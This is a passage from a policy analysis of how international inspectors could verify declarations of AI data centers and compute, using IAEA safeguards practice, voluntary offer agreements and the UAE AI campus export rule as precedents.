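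Declaring hall A alone lets inspectors cover one clearly defined space with cameras, seals and meters. The IAEA's special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step is similar. But the halls have to be physically separate. If they share a cooling loop, inspectors can't match hall A's heat to its electricity use unless each hall has its own heat meter. A backup power cable between the halls would bypass the electricity meter, and a network cable could let chips in hall B join a job in hall A.

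Inspectors can reduce the gap without entering the bank's hall by metering its power. Hall B could hold 8,200 H100s if all 10 MW went to them. If a meter showed that the hall never drew more than 2 MW, the limit would be 1,640. Those chips would need 29 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but only 11 days to perform 10²⁴, the draft treaty's ceiling. One such undeclared hall is therefore a serious problem only if the threshold is low.

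Many such halls could be a serious problem under either. A hundred of them, linked together, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 107 days, so governments would need to limit the total power of the halls they left out, as well as the power of each one.

Declaring only AI chips avoids drawing a boundary through the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest defining certain chips as AI chips and excluding the rest, as US export controls do, then confirming the result with self-reports and physical inspections. Most ordinary servers would need no accounting, but inspectors would still have to confirm that they are ordinary. They could do this by opening a random sample of racks. If one rack in 20 in a large hall held AI chips, opening 59 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, but a sample of that size would probably miss a single hidden rack.

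Declaring AI work by time suits a site that rarely does it. Suppose a weather center has 8,200 H100s and declares five days of AI training a month. During the other 25 days, the chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that the chips were simulating the weather on those days.

### Checking work that is not AI

Appendix A.7 of the report by Baker and colleagues is a short list of ways to deal with non-AI work on data center GPUs. The operator could remove the problem in one of two ways:

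- **Use other chips.** The weather center could run its simulations on conventional processors or on chips designed for that one task. The AI chips would then do only AI work, but the center might have to buy a second computer.
- **Use AI for the task.** The center could replace its simulation with a neural network, and inspectors could check the job as they would any other AI job. This is possible only where a neural network does the task well enough.

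Otherwise, the operator and the inspectors would have to work together:

- **Design a check for that kind of work.** It could resemble the method in which inspectors re-run randomly chosen stretches of training. A weather simulation looks like a good candidate, because it calculates one state of the atmosphere from the one before. Inspectors could start from a saved state and see whether they reached the next.
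- **Classify the job as non-AI.** Inspectors or software could examine the code, the movement of data or perhaps the design of the cluster.
- **Show the work openly.** A center with nothing confidential in its forecasts could simply let inspectors read the code and data.

The options are least helpful for secret work that needs AI chips and has no neural-network substitute, such as some weapons simulations. The operator could not show the code openly, and a special check would take time to develop. Classifying jobs from outside has worked in small tests such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, but not yet on large clusters. Scher and Thiergart think classifying jobs from power use and similar measurements is probably difficult against a state, but could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then record examples of each job and know that the labels were right.

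Mixed work can also make a compute account based on sensors ambiguous. Baker and colleagues point out that one set of readings may fit several jobs, each with a different number of operations. In their simplified example, one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who had run the larger job on each server could declare the smaller ones, reporting 200 operations instead of 400.

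Under the proposed remedy, inspectors would reject a declared arrangement that was wasteful. An operator that really wanted to run both jobs could have done twice as much work by swapping them between the servers. The rule is sensible, but an honest operator would need a way to justify an inefficient schedule, for example when a customer needed a quick answer.

### Managed access to sensitive sites

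Nuclear inspectors have long had to check some activities at a site while leaving others private. Under the additional protocol, a state gives the IAEA a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building and its use. The site includes buildings that provide essential services to the nuclear plant, even if they contain no nuclear material. The IAEA can ask to visit any place on the site, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already there for an inspection or design verification, the notice can be as short as two hours.

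Under the model protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the state can ask for managed access, which restricts a visit to stop the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state can name the places in advance. But the restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

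Managed access keeps inspectors from seeing details they do not need, so those details are not verified. The state and the agency can still disagree about which details inspectors need. Under the protocol, the agency also must not check the state's additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors may leave many buildings unvisited.

This suggests a compromise for the building with four halls. The landlord could describe all of them briefly, while only the AI company and the cloud provider kept detailed accounts. If power readings in the bank's hall looked odd, inspectors could visit with the screens off and open only enough racks to look for AI chips. Such visits would work much better for finding chips than for finding jobs, because moving thousands of chips within 24 hours would be difficult and conspicuous, while an operator could stop a training run in seconds.

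### Short-notice visits to centrifuge plants

At centrifuge plants, the most sensitive area is also the one inspectors most need to see. The design and arrangement of the machines are commercial secrets and could help another country build its own plant. But an operator could use the same machines to enrich uranium beyond the declared level.

The IAEA's answer is limited frequency unannounced access, which it says applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Inspectors do much of their work outside the cascade area, which holds the centrifuges. They can also enter that area at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take nuclear material and environmental samples, and apply or check seals. How often they enter and what they do there depend on the plant's design and operation.

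Together with the work outside, the visits are meant to reveal in time whether someone has diverted a significant quantity of uranium or produced that much at a higher enrichment than declared. The limits on access protect the enrichment technology, but they also prevent the agency from watching the cascades continuously, so it has to infer what happened between visits from its measurements, samples and seals.

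Environmental samples make those inferences much stronger, because particles of uranium can remain after the operator has returned the plant to normal. A data hall offers no such samples. If inspectors relied only on catching a training run in progress, their chance of being there at the right time would be:

1 − (1 − *d* ÷ 365)ᵐ

Here, *d* is the length of the run in days and *m* is the number of randomly timed visits a year. With one visit a month on average, at least one visit would fall during a 12-day run about 33% of the time. Inspectors would need about 90 visits a year to raise this to 95%, and they would still have to recognize the run. Occasional visits are therefore better suited to checking chips and cables in a sensitive hall, with tamper-proof records covering the jobs.

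### Safeguards during a processing campaign

India has never joined the NPT, and its agreement with the IAEA covers only particular facilities and materials. In its 2006 plan for separating civil from military nuclear sites, India offered to accept safeguards in "campaign" mode at the Tarapur reprocessing plant. Inspectors would apply safeguards only while the plant processed safeguarded fuel.

The IAEA's rules from the 1960s cover safeguarded fuel at a reprocessing plant that is not itself under safeguards. By agreement with the state, the agency at first applies its procedures only where the fuel is stored. It extends them to other parts of the plant when the fuel moves there, and ends them when no safeguarded material remains.

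A campaign is the period between two "wash-outs" of nuclear material from the processing equipment. If possible, the operator keeps safeguarded material apart from other material and measures each separately. If not, the agency safeguards everything processed during the campaign. The state and the agency then choose which part of the output will stay under safeguards, allowing for normal losses.

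Suppose a campaign combines 60 kg of safeguarded plutonium with 40 kg of other plutonium of the same composition, and the plant recovers 99 kg. If the 1 kg loss is split in proportion to the two amounts, 59.4 kg remains under safeguards, and the state may use the other 39.6 kg as before.

Campaign safeguards keep the plant's other work confidential, including any work for weapons, but leave it unverified. The plant may also change between inspectors' visits.

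A data center could run campaigns too. Before and after a declared job, the operator could clear the chips' memory, and inspectors could confirm this by filling it with random data, as in Cankaya's proposal. India's promise concerned particular nuclear material, so inspectors could leave when that material did. But if a state promised not to exceed a training threshold anywhere, inspecting only the campaigns would not be enough, because the promise would also cover the periods between them. The method would suit a narrower agreement, such as one in which a foreign company lets a data center train a particular model and wants to know that no copy stays behind.

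### The UAE campus

A planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi would serve several companies under government conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build and operate with several US companies. Its computing capacity would be reserved for the largest US cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The two governments promised to work together on stronger customer checks, and the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of US technology.

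*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* adds that approved Emirati organizations will work in a "Regulated Technology Environment", with extensive rules on physical security and cybersecurity, and regular audits. The trade publication Developing Telecoms quotes US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that American companies will operate the data centers.

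The export rule that followed in July 2026 approves users. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets three groups receive advanced chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government gives further notice. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.
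- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

The rule does not tie the chips to a particular hall or campus, and the space for G42's and Core42's addresses is blank. This is convenient for the companies but a poor basis for a site account, because an exporter can know that a buyer is approved while an inspector does not know where the chips are. A US export control officer in the country works with the local authorities to prevent diversion, so there is some local enforcement.

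Approved companies may also have very different customers. Core42 has agreed with Microsoft to build a cloud for Abu Dhabi's government that can handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to Developing Telecoms. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' concern that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The July rule leaves other controls on end uses and end users in force, so the November rule on remote access presumably applies to G42 as well. Officials would need reliable records of G42's cloud customers to enforce it.

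After Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, officials began to reconsider the plan for a single campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites four people who expect a network of data centers across the country instead. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in facilities inside mountains. G42 says work on the campus is going as planned, and the first 200 MW is still due this year.

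Separate military sites would make it easier to keep inspectors away from secret work, but the government could then hold AI chips in places that inspectors never saw. A declaration written for one 10-square-mile campus would also need new boundaries and would have to describe the links between the sites. The July rule would need neither change, because its approvals apply to the companies wherever they build.

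## Declaring only some facilities: the record of the voluntary offer agreements

A government that agreed to declare its data centers would probably keep some off the list, starting with the ones its military uses. The five nuclear-weapon states already do this with nuclear plants under their voluntary offer agreements.

### Why the nuclear-weapon states made offers

In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community objected to the plan to inspect only countries without nuclear weapons. They worried that inspectors could disrupt a plant's work or learn its trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither risk. By late that year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the history that accompanies the US treaty text in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement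 Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all US nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. The offers helped win over West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries. France's agreement came into force in 1981 (Bonino and Oddou, *Safeguards in France*, 2019), the Soviet Union's in 1985, and China's in September 1989 (IAEA, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988*, 1989).

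When governments drew up the IAEA's new safeguards rules in 1970–71, they realized that the United States and the United Kingdom had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. Unequal treatment at these plants would matter most to foreign competitors, so a few inspections could achieve much of the offers' purpose.

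### How the five agreements differ

Under all five voluntary offer agreements, the state writes the list of facilities and the IAEA selects from it. The other terms vary, and Adams (2017) notes in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements* that few people understand the differences well.

| State | What it offers | Can it withdraw material? | Extra IAEA visits under its additional protocol |
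|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All facilities except those associated with activities of direct national security significance | Yes, with advance notice | Similar to those in states without nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | All civil facilities, with exclusions only for national security | Yes, for national security reasons | Limited |
| France | Certain civil facilities | Yes | Limited |
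| Russia | Some peaceful facilities of its choice | Yes, with notice | None |
| China | Some civil facilities | Yes | None |

The withdrawal entries for France and China are based on the IAEA's annual conclusion, which refers to withdrawals under all five states' agreements. The column on extra visits comes from Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly review of nuclear disarmament and safeguards.

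Russia inherited the Soviet agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). The Soviet Union offered several power stations and research reactors. The only Russian facility under safeguards in 2024 was a storage site, so the list has evidently changed since. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also describes an offer of "some" facilities.

Less goes unchecked in France than the table suggests, because inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, cover all the country's civil nuclear material. *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France* reports nearly 180 material balance areas in total. In 2024, 17 facilities with 38 of these areas were open to regular IAEA inspections.

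### The US list

The US government alone decides which facilities are eligible. It can leave out any facility associated with activities of direct national security significance, and it can add or remove facilities at any time. If the IAEA has already selected a facility, the government must normally give notice before removing it and state the amount and composition of the nuclear material there. In exceptional circumstances, it can remove the facility without notice.

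The IAEA then has two ways to select a facility from the list. Under the main agreement, it applies full safeguards, including routine inspections. Under a separate protocol, the operator supplies design information, keeps accounts and sends reports, but the IAEA does not carry out routine inspections. Australia and others wanted every eligible facility to carry some of the burden. The IAEA feared that reports from all of them would overwhelm its staff, so negotiators let it choose which facilities had to report.

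When the IAEA selects a plant for inspection, the operator fills in the usual design questionnaire and negotiates the details with the agency and the US government. A government employee accompanies the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil plants, explains in *IAEA Safeguards* that the government can shield proprietary or sensitive details. The operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data in another way.

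The Senate received the U.S. voluntary offer agreement in February 1978 and approved it unanimously in July 1980, with several understandings attached. One was that the president would set up an interagency group to manage the agreement. The secretary of state also submits updated lists of facilities to Congress for review.

The procedure is slow. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* shows that the 2019 update to the agency's part of the list was still awaiting approval in December 2020.

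### What inspectors have visited

White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the most detailed US record. As of 2017, about 300 US facilities were eligible for IAEA inspection, and the agency had inspected about 20 since 1981.

| Period | Inspections | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 209 | 14: six power stations, six fuel fabrication plants, one store and one centrifuge plant |
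| 1994–2017 | More than 600 | Five Energy Department sites |
| 2014–2015 | 2 | One commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico |

These figures add up to more than 800. White-Horton and Lane give only a range for the total, 700 to 1,000, so the record is incomplete or the categories overlap slightly.

In the 1980s, the IAEA spread the burden among companies. It began in 1981 with two commercial reactors and one fuel fabrication plant, and until 1988 it switched to a different set about every two years. The agreement requires the IAEA to consider the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar firms. By the end of 1984, every commercial plant making fuel for US power reactors had been subject to either inspection or reporting.

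The United States put the centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, on the list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the next month. Inspectors made unannounced visits to the cascade halls. The Energy Department canceled the project in June 1985, and the plant came off the list after its nuclear material was removed.

The purpose of US inspections changed in 1993, when President Bill Clinton promised to put nuclear material that the military no longer needed under safeguards. Inspectors began visiting stores of surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium to show that the United States was not reversing its disarmament. As the government moved or processed this material, the number of sites fell. By December 2020, inspectors were visiting only one US facility, a plutonium vault at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Three fuel fabrication plants and the New Mexico enrichment plant were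 submitting reports.

The latest comparison for all five states is for 2024:

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards | Recent inspections |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | The IAEA publishes no figure |
| France | One fuel fabrication plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | 10 visits, 61 person-days in 2024 |
| Russia | One store | The IAEA publishes no figure |
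| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two stores | 37 in 2024, 31 in 2025 |
| United States | One store | Monthly as of 2017 |

That makes ten facilities in five countries with large nuclear industries. India, which is outside the NPT, had 16 by itself. Inspection effort in France has also fallen. By Bonino and Oddou's figures, the IAEA made 19 inspection visits there in 2017, totaling 122 person-days, about twice the 2024 level.

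Britain comes closest to the arrangement Australia wanted, in which every facility shares the burden. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records more than 1,000 reports that year, with about 500,000 lines of data, and 31 inspections, which covered four facilities on two sites. The IAEA therefore receives accounts for far more material than it inspects.

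The offers helped get the NPT accepted, but they no longer do much to equalize the burden on companies. An American reactor operator can now expect no IAEA inspections, while a Japanese one is inspected routinely. At an NPT meeting in 2025, non-aligned states again called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards.

### What the IAEA concludes

For 2024, the IAEA found no sign that any of the five states had withdrawn safeguarded material without declaring it. It concluded that nuclear material "in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied" had stayed in peaceful activities, unless the state had withdrawn it "as provided for in the agreements".

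If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities in a state with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its conclusion for a nuclear-weapon state does not cover facilities that the state left off the list or that the IAEA did not select.

The withdrawal clause also matters because it lets the government move inspected material into weapons production. Suppose a selected US vault holds 1,000 kg of plutonium, and the government gives notice, removes 300 kg and sends it to a weapons plant. Inspectors count the remaining 700 kg, the books balance and the IAEA reaches its usual conclusion. The government has broken no rule, because the agreement does not limit how the United States uses its nuclear material.

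States do use this right. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) quotes the IAEA as reporting no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom in 2022, which implies that there were some in China and the United States. The IAEA's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan has no exception for withdrawals, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that everything under safeguards there stayed in peaceful use.

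The IAEA also plans inspections differently in the five states with voluntary offer agreements. In many other states, it analyzes how the state could obtain material for a weapon, then directs inspections at the shortest and most sensitive routes. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states but had not yet assessed whether to use the method under voluntary offer agreements. One reason not to hurry is that the five states already have nuclear weapons.

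### What a list of data centers could achieve

Governments could create similar lists for AI. Each would name the data centers it was willing to open to inspection, and an international body would choose among them. No government has proposed exactly this, but it would fit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which describes a gradual route that starts with voluntary disclosures.

The most certain benefit of declaring only some facilities is practice. In 1962, the IAEA inspected four US reactors to test its procedures on different designs. Inspectors could use a few volunteered data centers in the same way to test chip counts, cable checks and meters. The paperwork also needs testing. British domestic rules and the international agreement require different formats, so ONR is still helping the IAEA understand differences between the records at British sites and the reports the IAEA receives.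 Governments would benefit from finding such problems before a discrepancy could cause a diplomatic crisis.

A list could also make inspections fairer. A country that hosts a few large data centers might refuse to open them if the United States and China kept all of theirs closed. The nuclear precedent suggests that an offer to open some facilities can overcome this objection, at least long enough to get a treaty signed. To keep the burden fair afterward, inspectors would have to keep visiting commercial sites and rotate among the companies. A permanent inspection post at one government-owned data center would not reassure a foreign cloud company worried about its competitors.

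Third, random inspections would provide some confidence in the declarations. Suppose a state lists 40 data centers and inspectors choose six at random each year. If one declaration is false, they have a 15% chance of selecting that site in a given year and a 56% chance over five years. But under rules like those in the US agreement, the state could remove the site from the list as soon as inspectors chose it. A compute agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a final inspection before any removal took effect.

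The list would need frequent updates. If approval took a year, the entry for a site growing as fast as Colossus 2 would be out of date before inspectors saw it.

### Why a partial list could not verify a cap

Suppose a treaty limits each state to 5 million H100-equivalents. One state lists sites with 3.2 million, and inspectors verify every chip. They then know that the state has at least 3.2 million, but they can't confirm that it has at most 5 million, because it may have unlisted sites. The state would break the cap if those sites held more than 1.8 million, which is only slightly more than Colossus 2 has now.

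Under a voluntary list, a state may leave out a data center for national security reasons, so inspectors who spotted an unlisted one on a satellite image would have no grounds for a complaint. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, by contrast, an undeclared enrichment plant is evidence of a violation.

Chip records could narrow the uncertainty. If factory and customs data showed that the state had received 6 million H100-equivalents in total, its unlisted sites could hold no more than 2.8 million, apart from smuggled or unrecorded chips. But the possible total would still be 1 million above the cap, so the state would have to prove that it had scrapped or exported at least 1 million H100-equivalents.

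The right to withdraw would be just as damaging to a limit on training. Suppose the government gives notice and moves 200,000 H100s from a listed campus to a secret one. The listed campus's account would still balance because the government reported the removal, but at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 88 days.

The national-security exclusion could also be much broader for AI than for nuclear power. In the US nuclear agreement, it applies to whole facilities. If an AI campus did 2% of its work for the military, a government using the same wording could leave out the entire campus. Excluding only a physically separate hall would leave out much less, but the operator would have to keep the military work in that hall.

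A partial list is better suited to verifying a minimum. The US agreement sets such a minimum for material that other agreements had already placed under safeguards. The United States can substitute other material, as long as the amount and composition remain at least equivalent. Britain similarly intends to keep its current quantity of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards when it starts moving the containers to another store at Sellafield. A state could likewise promise to keep at least 2 million H100-equivalents available for civilian use. Inspectors who found 3.2 million at listed sites, with evidence that the work there was civilian, could confirm that the state had kept its promise without knowing what it had elsewhere.

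### Voluntary access to AI companies

Some AI companies made a different kind of voluntary offer in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

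These arrangements resemble the nuclear offers because outsiders get access by consent and on agreed terms. But the companies have opened only parts of their work to evaluators. They have not declared their compute by giving an international body a list of data centers and chips to check. They also cannot declare a government's own data centers, which a cap on national computing capacity would have to include.
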